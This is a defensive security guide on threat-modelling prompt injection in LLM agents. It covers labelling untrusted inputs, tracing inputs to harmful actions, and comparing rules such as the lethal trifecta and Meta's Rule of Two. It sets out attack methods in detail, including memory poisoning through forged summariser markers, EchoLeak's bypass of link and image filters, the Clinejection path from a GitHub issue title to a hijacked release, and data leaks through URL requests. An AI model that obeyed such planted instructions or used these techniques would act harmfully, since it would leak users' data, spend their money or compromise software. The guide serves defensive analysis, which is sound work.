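*SPA* (2026) points out that a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, however neutral it sounds. Otherwise an attacker could make an instruction trusted by having the agent rewrite it. Everything the model writes after reading untrusted text has to be treated as untrusted, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context influenced which words of the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) makes the same conservative assumption.

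The "untrusted" label can spread to data an attacker didn't write. In *Trident* (2026), if an agent pays the amount on an untrusted invoice, the account balance becomes untrusted too, because whoever wrote the invoice influenced it. The decision to act can also depend on untrusted data. If an agent creates a calendar entry only when an email tells it to, the entry is untrusted even if its wording comes from a fixed template.

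An analyst can apply the rule by hand:

1. Mark every channel that an outsider can write to directly.
2. For each agent that reads a marked channel, find every place it can write to.
3. Mark any input channel that reads from one of those places.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new marks.

Suppose a support agent reads customers' tickets and writes articles for the staff wiki, and a finance agent consults the wiki before paying refunds. An analyst marks the tickets as untrusted on the first pass over the system diagram, and marks the wiki on the second because text from the tickets can reach it through the support agent. The finance agent therefore has an untrusted input, even though customers can't open the wiki. Software can track these labels while the agents run, but a few passes over the diagram are enough for the inventory.

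However, the marks may soon cover almost everything, and then they no longer help anyone decide what to protect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. One remedy is endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. An employee might approve a wiki article before the finance agent can use it, or ordinary code might check that a date field contains a date. The inventory should record who or what makes each endorsement, because an attacker who gets past it can use that input to reach the agent again.

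### A summary that carries an instruction into the next session

Labels most often disappear in memory. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the system added the summary to the agent's standing instructions when the same user returned.

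The attacker put hidden text in a web page and persuaded the user to give the assistant the link. The assistant read the page and answered normally, because the hidden text was aimed at the model call that would later write the summary. That call received the whole conversation, including the page, between markers showing its start and end. The hidden text contained forged markers that made the attacker's text appear to be outside the conversation, among the summariser's own instructions. The summariser copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under a made-up topic heading, "validation goal".

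Several days later, the user came back to book another trip. The assistant booked it and, following its stored instructions, also sent the details to the attacker's server in a web address it requested. The user hadn't opened a suspicious page in that session, and nothing in the reply looked odd. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such memories for up to a year.

Unit 42 demonstrated this once, with Amazon's optional protections off, and Amazon replied that turning them on would mitigate the attack. Each user also had a separate memory, so the instruction could harm only the person who had supplied the link. Other systems may lack that separation. Schneider warns of summaries that one user's session creates and another user's session reads days later. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports that in April 2026 Unit 42 found that the starter kit for a related Amazon product created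 permissions that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. Amazon said that nobody should use those permissions in a production system.

How often such attacks work depends partly on how the agent reads its memory. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in one session and a clean request in the next, with only the stored data carried over. The attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average. Once the agent had stored the harmful content, it always read that content in the next session if the system loaded the store by default, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. The inventory should therefore distinguish memory that the system always loads from memory that the agent looks up.

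Coding agents often use memory that loads in every session. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that Cline and Gemini CLI save learned rules as project files and add them to the system prompt of later sessions. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil and Sunku, 2026) found that outside content could not easily make Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their memory files, but that instructions already in those files could take effect. If the files are in a shared repository, a contributor may be able to add such instructions through a code change, without tricking the agent into writing them.

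A planted instruction doesn't always work. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), malicious memory files that told agents to leave out security checks changed the share of secure code by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

Results were worse for ordinary business decisions. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents read documents containing unauthorised rules, such as one naming a different company to receive reimbursements. Agents that had stored the rule followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In more than half of the cases, they also completed the task with no visible sign of trouble. The agents had explicit instructions to adopt a convention from the documents, so these figures don't show how often an agent would store such a rule unprompted. The paper's distinction between permission to supply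 information and permission to set rules applies to both memory and suppliers.

A memory can keep that distinction only if it records where each statement came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested 49 combinations of models and memory-condensing methods, and 48 produced memories that no longer distinguished authorised sources from unauthorised ones. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that condensing can also remove the suspicious wording while keeping the instruction, which makes a later scan less useful. Of the four detectors Xie and colleagues tried, the best caught 14.8% of attacks when they first arrived and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared.

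### Pasted text, colleagues and hijacked accounts

Text that a user pastes into the chat fits neither category well. It arrives labelled as the user's own, like the group messages in OpenClaw, although a stranger may have written it. A user who pastes an email wants help with it but may not have checked it for hidden instructions. Marking everything the user types as untrusted would make every agent look equally dangerous, so it is better to list pasted text as a separate channel. An attacker has to persuade someone to paste the text, which is harder than sending an email, and the agent reads it only when that happens. If the interface has a separate box for pasted text, the software can label it correctly.

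A colleague may write a document in good faith and still include a supplier's quotation, a customer's complaint or a summary that an agent wrote. Few documents record where each part came from. An analyst could reasonably trust colleagues' files if the agent only drafts meeting notes. But if the agent can change salaries, employees' documents should count as untrusted even when they contain no outside text, because the company presumably wouldn't let every employee tell the agent to make those changes.

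Trusting an author means trusting whoever controls their account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still rate the intruder's comments as approved. Sometimes an attacker can impersonate the owner without access to the account. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows an email disguised as the owner's note to themselves. OpenClaw wrote its contents into the owner's permanent profile and left the email out of the summary it gave the owner.

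The inventory can record what each trusted entry depends on, such as a maintainer's password or a check that the sender's address is genuine. The analyst can then trace the worst consequences again, assuming that safeguard has failed. Taking over an account is harder than writing to a public inbox, so these entries may rank lower, but the security of an agent that can empty a bank account shouldn't depend on one employee keeping a password safe.

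## Tracing each input to the worst actions it could cause

The inventory lists the inputs an attacker could write to. The second step is to work out, for each one, the worst thing the attacker could get the agent to do. Security engineers already do this for ordinary software with source–sink analysis, which needs only a few changes to work for agents.

### Sources and sinks

In source–sink analysis, a source is a place where an attacker's data can enter a program, and a sink is an operation that does harm if the attacker controls it, such as running a command or changing a database. The analyst looks for a route from a source to a sink. If text from a web form can reach the command line without being checked, the program is vulnerable.

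OpenAI applies the same analysis to ChatGPT. A source is any way to influence the system, and the sinks include sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. An agent that can pay bills but reads only what its owner types has a sink but no source. An agent that reads the open web but has no tools to act with has many sources, and its only sink is the answer it gives the user.

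An analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next in ordinary code, but not through a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) notes that established analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply as a source, so they miss every path that runs through the model. Newer software tries to recover those paths, but an analyst working by hand can assume, as in the inventory, that anything in the context can influence anything the model writes. The analyst then only has to find out what the model's output can do.

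Tracing an input to the actions it could cause can take some work. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) notes that agent frameworks often hide the links between inputs and operations behind plugins, handoffs between agents, and functions that the program registers at runtime.

### The tracing algorithm

A hijacked agent can make more than one call. It might read a file, find a password there, log in to another system with it, and read what that system holds. The analyst therefore has to repeat the trace until it turns up nothing new.

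1. Start with one untrusted input. List everything else in the context when the agent reads it, and every tool the agent can call at that point.
2. For each tool, write down the arguments it accepts and the credentials it uses. If a tool accepts any email address, the attacker can write to any email address, whatever the designer had in mind.
3. Add whatever those calls would make newly readable, such as files and passwords, or newly callable, such as other agents and scheduled jobs. Note which earlier item made each addition possible.
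4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the additions until a full pass adds nothing.
5. Choose the most harmful outcome from the resulting list.

If *R*₀ is the starting list and *F*(*R*) is everything that somebody with *R* could gain in one more step, each pass computes

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ *F*(*R*ₖ),

and the trace ends when *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ. Mathematicians call the final set the closure of the starting set, and Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, defines an agent's reach in the same way, as the closure of what its tools do. *SoK* (2025), a review of mismatches between trust and permission in agents, uses the more vivid "blast radius" for the resources someone can get to in a network of permissions. The list never shrinks, so the trace must end as long as there is a finite number of things to add. An analyst who tried to list every possible email would never finish, so the entry should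 be "send any text to any address".

The notes from step 3 record the attack path for each outcome, which is the chain of steps from the source to that outcome. They also show where a control could break the chain.

The trace has to include every tool in the session, even if each one looks harmless alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that harm to agents comes from combinations of actions the agent is permitted to take. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can call. They describe an attack in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Users often mix tools from several suppliers, so the trace needs to be repeated whenever a user adds one. Rules of thumb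 such as the "lethal trifecta" are a quicker way to check for particular combinations.

The list will contain some outcomes that are hard to bring about, because the trace assumes every step works. Analysts decide how much weight to give a long, fragile path during the ranking.

### A calendar assistant that can only read

Suppose an assistant has two tools, one that reads the user's calendar and one that opens a web address and returns the page. The assistant can't send email, create events or edit anything. Anyone can send the user an invitation, so the calendar is an untrusted input.

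| Pass | What the attacker gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Control of both tools | The agent has read the attacker's invitation |
| 1 | Every appointment, with its guests and notes | The calendar tool uses the user's account |
| 1 | A request to any web address | The web tool accepts any address |
| 2 | A copy of the appointments on the attacker's server | An address can contain any text the agent has read |
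| 2 | A way to send the agent new instructions | The page that comes back enters the context |
| 3 | Nothing new | |

The leak works because requesting a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly record these addresses in their logs. The invitation only has to make the agent look up the week's appointments, add them to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and request that address, even if no such page exists. If the request happens in the background, the user may never notice that the attacker has received their appointments.

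Both tools count as read-only under the Model Context Protocol. Developers can attach a label called readOnlyHint to a tool to indicate that it doesn't modify its environment, and opening a web page normally doesn't. A program that trusts this label may skip the confirmation prompt, but an attacker can steal data without modifying anything. A separate label, openWorldHint, indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties, which is closer to what the analyst needs to know. Developers can set either label wrongly, so the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise against relying on them for security.

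The trace is more useful if it records what each tool can bring into the context and who receives the tool's arguments. The calendar tool sends its arguments to the calendar provider, but the web tool sends them to whoever runs the site, who could be the attacker.

A list of trusted sites would reduce the risk, but OpenAI warns that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's safeguard lets the agent open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing someone's appointments would fail the check, and the agent would have to try another site or show the user a warning.

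Even then, the attacker may learn a little from which address the agent requests. If the attacker publishes 32 pages and the crawler finds them all, a request for one of them conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, enough to identify a letter of the alphabet. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make this harder but still leave a small leak.

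Some sinks don't appear on the tool list. Willison (2024) pointed out that chat systems such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch any link posted in them to show a preview. A chatbot that can only post messages there can therefore also cause web requests. The analyst has to check what the software that displays the agent's output does with it.

### Choosing the tool and changing one argument

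An attacker may not need to change which tool the agent calls. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) distinguishes tool hijack from parameter manipulation, also known as argument manipulation. In tool hijack, the attacker gets the agent to call a tool of the attacker's choosing. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool for the user's task but with a value the attacker has supplied.

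Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill. In a tool hijack, an email might cause the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. In an argument manipulation, a forged email gives a new account number for the electricity company, and the agent pays the correct amount to the wrong account. The user expects a payment, so a confirmation box would not seem suspicious, and few people know their electricity company's account number by heart.

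A trace that says only "can make payments" will miss this distinction. It should list the arguments separately, with the people who could choose each one:

| Argument | Where the agent gets it | Who could choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The bill, or a later email about it | Anyone who can email the user |
| Amount | The bill | Anyone who can send a convincing bill |
| Payment date | The user's request | The user |

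*Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps a similar record while an agent runs, using a graph that links every argument of every tool call to the user's prompt or the earlier calls that supplied its value. It treats values of unknown origin as hostile. It also counts how many consecutive untrusted retrievals fed into a value, since two or more suggest that an injection has passed through intermediate documents. An analyst can draw the same graph by hand at the design stage for the agent's most common tasks.

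Russinovich's experiments suggest that defences against tool hijacking may not stop attackers from manipulating the arguments an agent passes to its tools. CounterSteer adjusts a model's internal activity as it reads tool results, so that it is less likely to treat them as instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it cut the attack success rate on five open models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. It largely stopped tool hijacks but only partly stopped argument manipulation. Russinovich could detect the model's decision to obey a hijack while it read the injected text, but could detect its decision to obey an argument manipulation only when it wrote the argument. This may be because the user wants the agent to take an account number from an email, so a false number needn't look like an instruction. Russinovich concludes that systems also need to check where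 arguments come from.

CounterSteer excludes cases in which the user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions, since obeying them is arguably correct. The trace should include those cases, because whoever can edit the document can still empty the account even if the model behaves as it should.

### Exfiltration

In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), an unopened email leaked private data through an image address. Ravia (2025) announced the discovery for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* and called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation".

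*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could not send email. An analyst looking for a tool that could send data to a stranger would have found none. But Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, and the chat window automatically loaded any image in its answers.

Microsoft had put three safeguards along this path, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient.
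- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one of the standard ways to write them.
- The browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

The algorithm's third step should catch cases like the Teams service. Once the analyst adds "request an image from Teams" to the list, they can work out on the next pass that this action allows a request to any server on the internet. Aim Labs built a working version of the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

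An agent can leak data it has already seen without looking anything else up. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested whether an injection could make a simulated banking agent email out personal data it had seen during its task. Most of the six models, which are now old, complied in about 20% of cases. A request for the password alone failed on every model except Llama 4, while a request for the account balance and address worked 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the attacker asked for the password together with two other details, four of the six models revealed it at least some of the time. If a password is in the context, the trace should list it as reachable, even if the model refused to reveal it in a test.

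### Unauthorised transactions

One of the two campaigns that Mascellino reported in July 2026 targeted coding agents that can spend money. The attackers built a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text on the page presented buying a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error.

Zscaler, which found the site, gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini made the payment. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam asked for, so those transfers don't show that any real agent fell for it.

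The worst consequence here is the loss of everything the payment tool can spend, because the attacker can choose the amount and nothing limits it. The attackers asked for only $3, possibly because a small fee looks routine. A daily limit of $10 in the payment code would reduce the worst case to $10 a day. An instruction in the prompt to spend carefully wouldn't change it, because the method assumes that the model is obeying the attacker.

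### System changes

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations by its own count. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan described the consequences in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

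The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, so a single pass of the trace would have looked fairly reassuring. The only secret directly within reach was the key that the project used to pay for Claude. Further passes reveal a longer path:

1. The attacker's issue title gets the agent to run a command on the temporary machine that is handling the issue.
2. From that machine, the attacker can replace files in a cache that the project's automated jobs share.
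3. The nightly release job loads software from the cache and runs it. This job has the credentials for publishing Cline.
4. Those credentials also work for the ordinary version, so the attacker can send code to every user whose copy updates automatically.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command every time. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January but heard nothing until publishing it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the agent from the LivePI tests. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads over eight hours.

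Khan calls an issue title the most obvious route for stealing the token but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. LWN reports as fact that the attacker did. Failures in the nightly job suggest that someone tampered with the cache around the beginning of February. The path from issue title to token existed either way, and nobody would have found it by looking only at the agent's own permissions.

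### Persistence and spread

Some actions are harmful mainly because of what they allow later. An analyst can find them by asking what would remain if the operator noticed the attack and restarted the agent.

Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its own tools and sort them into ten kinds of effect. Six kinds could outlast a reset of the agent's context: changing a code repository, changing an external service, publishing something, sending a message, scheduling a later session, and starting another agent. Removing every tool that reached the network would not have eliminated any of these six. Scheduling deserves particular attention because it lets a hijacked agent leave instructions for its own next session, and deleting the attacker's email wouldn't cancel that session.

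Attackers can also exploit an agent's memory, as Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant showed. In an experiment Chu cites, an attacker who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time.

An injection can also spread from agent to agent, as one did through forwarded emails in the demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. Suppose each hijacked agent tries to start *b* others, and the system approves each request with probability *p*. Each agent then starts *bp* new ones on average. The chain eventually dies out if *bp* is 1 or less, but may keep growing if *bp* is more than 1. If each agent makes eight requests and the system refuses 80% of them, an average of 1.6 still succeed, so the number of hijacked agents can increase even though most requests fail. Takashita therefore recommends a fixed limit on the total number of agents.

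Two kinds of agent can sustain an infection together even if neither could alone. For example, if a hijacked email assistant infects an average of 0.6 other email assistants and 0.7 coding agents, and a hijacked coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.7 email assistants, then each hijacked agent infects 1.3 others and the infection grows. Within either kind alone, each would infect only 0.6 others and the infection would die out. An analyst who follows messages only between agents of the same kind would therefore miss the growth. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case with a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 when the agents are isolated and what they store is restricted.

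Matsuoka studied a more elaborate scenario, in which instructions lie dormant in many agents until a trigger sets off mass destruction. Matsuoka found no public record of such an attack up to early August 2026, although researchers had demonstrated its parts separately.

### Misleading answers

In the other campaign Zscaler found, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for AI models to treat it as the official one and rank it first in answers to questions about DeBank. Zscaler removed the payment tools from its test agent and asked the agent to identify trustworthy DeBank sites.

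Zscaler reported that two of the 26 models accepted the fake site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. No model accepted the fake when it was also given the real site. Giving an agent a reliable reference may therefore help, but the user has to know which site is real, or the operator has to supply the reference.

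The trace should treat the user as a sink and record what a reasonable person would do with a false answer, such as connect a wallet to a fake site or skip a medical appointment. Controls on outgoing data don't stop a false answer from misleading the user. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) welcomed, limits the web requests that could leak a user's data, but OpenAI acknowledges that an injection could still make a response less accurate.

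### Agents that can reach almost anything

The trace is short for a narrow agent like the calendar assistant. But an agent with a shell, a program for running any command on a computer, can write its own tools, and one that controls the user's browser can use every site where the user is logged in. Such agents have too many possible actions to list usefully, so the worst consequence of every input becomes "anything". That may be nearly true, but it doesn't help a team decide what to fix.

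Takashita found that credentials marked a more useful boundary for the coding agent than tool visibility did. The agent had 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start of the session and 100 appeared only after a search. The 43 visible tools covered all ten kinds of effect. Takashita then considered what the agent could still do if, for each effect, every tool that provided it were removed except the shell. The agent could still achieve five of the ten, including changing files, reaching the network and reading secrets. It would lose the other five, such as publishing and messaging people, because the shell lacked the necessary credentials.

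The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one session in which the agent did the sorting based on its tools' descriptions. But the reason for the split is general. Removing a tool from the list doesn't take away an ability that the shell also provides, while withholding a credential often does.

The analyst can therefore stop listing individual actions and describe the agent's reach by account, network and data store. For an imaginary coding agent on a developer's laptop, the result might look like this:

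| | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Every identity the agent can use, and what that identity may do | The developer's GitHub account, which can read 40 private repositories and change 12 |
| Networks | Every place the agent can send data to or fetch it from | Any internet address, and the company's internal network |
| Data stores | Everything the agent can read, change or delete | The developer's files, including saved passwords, and a test database with real customer records |

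The team can now state the worst consequence as a checkable claim: "Anyone who can open an issue in the public repository can copy all 40 private repositories and the customer records to a server of their choice." Saved passwords may give access to more accounts, so the analyst should repeat the passes until a pass adds nothing to the table.

The worst actions an input could cause often depend on what the user's account can access. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could lead coding agents to sensitive data through the developer's permissions. Even if the developer is using the agent for only one project, the attacker can reach anything the developer has access to.

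For a browser agent, each logged-in site counts as an account. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security in which another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This attack used a malicious extension instead of planted text, but a hijacked browser agent can reach the same accounts either way. Running the agent in a separate browser profile, logged in only to the sites it needs, would make the table much shorter.

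The table also shows whether a proposed restriction would help. Suppose the team moves the coding agent into a sandbox with one repository, a credential for only that repository, and network access to only a mail server. The team can then remove the other 39 repositories and the customer records from the table. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that a sandbox doesn't prevent the misuse of functions it allows, giving email as an example. The agent could still send the remaining repository to anyone in a plausible-looking message, so the entry under "Networks" should read "anyone with an email address".

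## Rules that flag dangerous combinations of abilities

Someone who only wants to connect one more tool to an assistant is unlikely to do a full trace, because it takes time. There are several short rules they can use instead. Each rule lists a few broad abilities that are dangerous together, so a person can check an agent against it in minutes.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

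- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that brings an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The calendar assistant from the previous section has all three with only two tools. Sometimes one tool is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. In other cases the combination appears only when someone connects two harmless-looking tools. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case reported by Snyk Labs, in which one server fetched web pages and the other converted files to Markdown, including files on the user's machine. Hidden text on a web page could make the agent read a local file with the second server and send it out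 with the first.

An agent that lacks any one of the three can't leak data in this way. Willison (2026) considers external communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Checking that the restriction is complete is harder. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that the search tool in Notion's agent also accepted web addresses, so hidden text in a PDF could make the agent "search" for an address containing a company's client list.

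Anthropic had been more careful with the tool that Claude's chat service uses to open web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, addresses from search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site directed Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter, and the sequence of requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

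### From Chromium's rule to Meta's

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent without access to private data can still delete a website or empty a wallet. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, was an attempt to include such harms.

Meta modelled its rule on *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Chromium's rule allows a piece of code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory, which may let an attacker take over the program. A programmer who needs to process images from the internet can write the code in a safe language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept images only from a source whose identity the browser can verify cryptographically. Willison (2025)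 dates the rule, published in *Chromium Docs*, to 2019. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that has all three properties, though Chromium acknowledges that some of its existing code does.

Meta's version allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

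If a task needs all three abilities without starting a fresh context, the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

Unlike a Chromium programmer, who can replace an unsafe language, an agent's developer can't replace the language model with one that nobody can confuse. If the model counts as the unsafe component, Chromium's rule would let an agent have untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule instead divides privilege into [B] and [C] and lets an agent that reads untrusted input have either one. The main criticism of Meta's rule is about one of the pairs this allows.

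### Email-Bot in three configurations

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. In the example, a spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot can follow them because it has all three properties. Meta describes three ways to stop this attack.

In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. This protection fails if somebody takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards an attacker's text.

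In the [AC] configuration, the email assistant can read and send anything but has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in Meta's example of a test environment for training. An injection could do little there, but an email assistant with no access to its user's email is of little use.

In the [AB] configuration, the agent reads everything but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This is the most useful of the three configurations, but its safety depends on who counts as a trusted recipient. Even emailing only the user can be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could contain images loaded from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the image requests could give an attacker working download links to the user's files.

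Email-Bot still has a restricted form of [C] in the [AB] configuration. So does Meta's travel assistant, which searches the web and knows the user's private details. It asks for confirmation before it books or pays, and it opens only addresses from trusted sources. In notes on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a practitioner observes that Meta has limited the tool's arguments here instead of removing the ability. The label [AB] is therefore accurate only if the restriction works. If the user approves every booking without reading it, the agent has all three properties, and Meta gives blind confirmation as an example of how a compliant design can fail.

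In Meta's [BC] example, a coding agent has access to production systems but reads only material by approved authors. The practitioner doubted that limiting the agent to such material would be easy, because most code changes carry no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them.

### Whether untrusted input and the power to act are safe together

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap of any two properties "Safe", as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule because it covered changes of state, which the trifecta left out, but on reflection objected to calling the combination of [A] and [C] safe. An agent that reads an attacker's text and can act on it may do harm without seeing any private data. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

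Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that [B] includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Ayzenberg's example was an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "Safe" to "Lower risk".

The reply deals with the most obvious counterexample, an agent that reads web pages and pays from the user's wallet. The wallet is a sensitive system, so the agent has [B] and therefore all three properties, and it needs supervision. But this reading of [B] makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts replies from a company's social media account. One reviewer might see only public text and label the agent [AC], while another might think of what a stranger could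 publish in the company's name and label it [ABC]. To settle it, they have to work out what the worst post could do, which is already part of a trace.

Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's own user. A sandboxed agent with internet access could send spam to thousands of strangers without affecting a system its user cares about. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

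According to the wiki page *Lethal Bifecta*, Andrew Bullen, the head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, proposed a simpler test at a conference in March 2026 that leaves out private data. Under this test, an agent is dangerous if it reads untrusted content and can take a sensitive action. Blue41's *beyond the lethal trifecta* gives the example of an assistant that makes an unauthorised payout without having the whole trifecta.

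Some writers have instead broadened the original term. *ASTELD* (2026) defines the trifecta's third part as the ability to communicate with external services or act on them. This definition still requires access to private data, so it also doesn't flag an agent that can only read web pages and spend money. A team that uses the word "trifecta" should state which definition it means.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

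Another rule comes from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes in the NCSC's post. The rule is that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A company wouldn't give an outsider access to its privileged tools, so a model reading the outsider's email shouldn't have that access either.

As a formula, if *P*(*i*) is the set of actions that person *i* may take, an agent that works for a user and has read text by people 1 to *n* may take only the actions in

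*P*(user) ∩ *P*(1) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*n*).

This rule covers people who are only partly trusted, such as an employee who may book meeting rooms but not change salaries. Under the other rules, the analyst must label that employee's documents either trusted or untrusted. With this rule, an agent that has read them can still book a room for a manager but can't change anyone's pay.

Taken literally, the rule would stop an agent from opening any more of the user's messages once it had opened one from a stranger, because the stranger has no right to read the user's mailbox. A developer could get around this by giving each message to a separate model call and having ordinary code list the resulting summaries for the user, with no model reading them all together.

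The rule also misses some leaks, because it limits what the agent may do next but doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Suppose the calendar assistant loads the week's appointments, and one of them is a stranger's invitation containing an injection. Anyone may open a public web page, including the stranger, so the rule still allows the assistant to open one and leak the appointments by putting them in the web address. The trifecta flags this case. To catch it with the privilege rule, a developer has to treat knowledge as a privilege too, and keep a stranger's text out of any context that contains data the stranger isn't allowed to see.

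### Where the rules disagree

The table applies the three rules to seven agents. It uses Ayzenberg's broad definition of [B] and assumes that nobody supervises the agent.

| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop | Worst result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise text from web pages, with no tools | Allowed | Allowed, [A] | Allowed | A false summary |
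| Read the user's calendar and open any web address | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged only if knowledge counts as a privilege | Stolen appointments |
| Read strangers' emails and private files, and answer the user in plain text | Allowed | Allowed, [AB] | Flagged | A false answer |
| Read web pages and pay from a wallet, with no private data | Allowed | Flagged | Flagged | An empty wallet |
| Read web pages and fill in public forms, with no access to the user's data or accounts | Allowed | Allowed, [AC] | Allowed | Spam or false reports sent to other people |
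| Read new insurance claims and look up old ones through a paid service | Allowed | Allowed, [AB] | Flagged | A large bill, and delays to genuine claims |
| Read documents by trusted colleagues and change salaries | Allowed | Allowed, [BC] | Flagged | Altered salaries |

In Blue41's example, injected text tells an insurance assistant to look up every previous claim one at a time and to retry after any failure. The cost rises and the lookup service starts rejecting requests, including those for genuine claims, even though the assistant doesn't leak or change anything.

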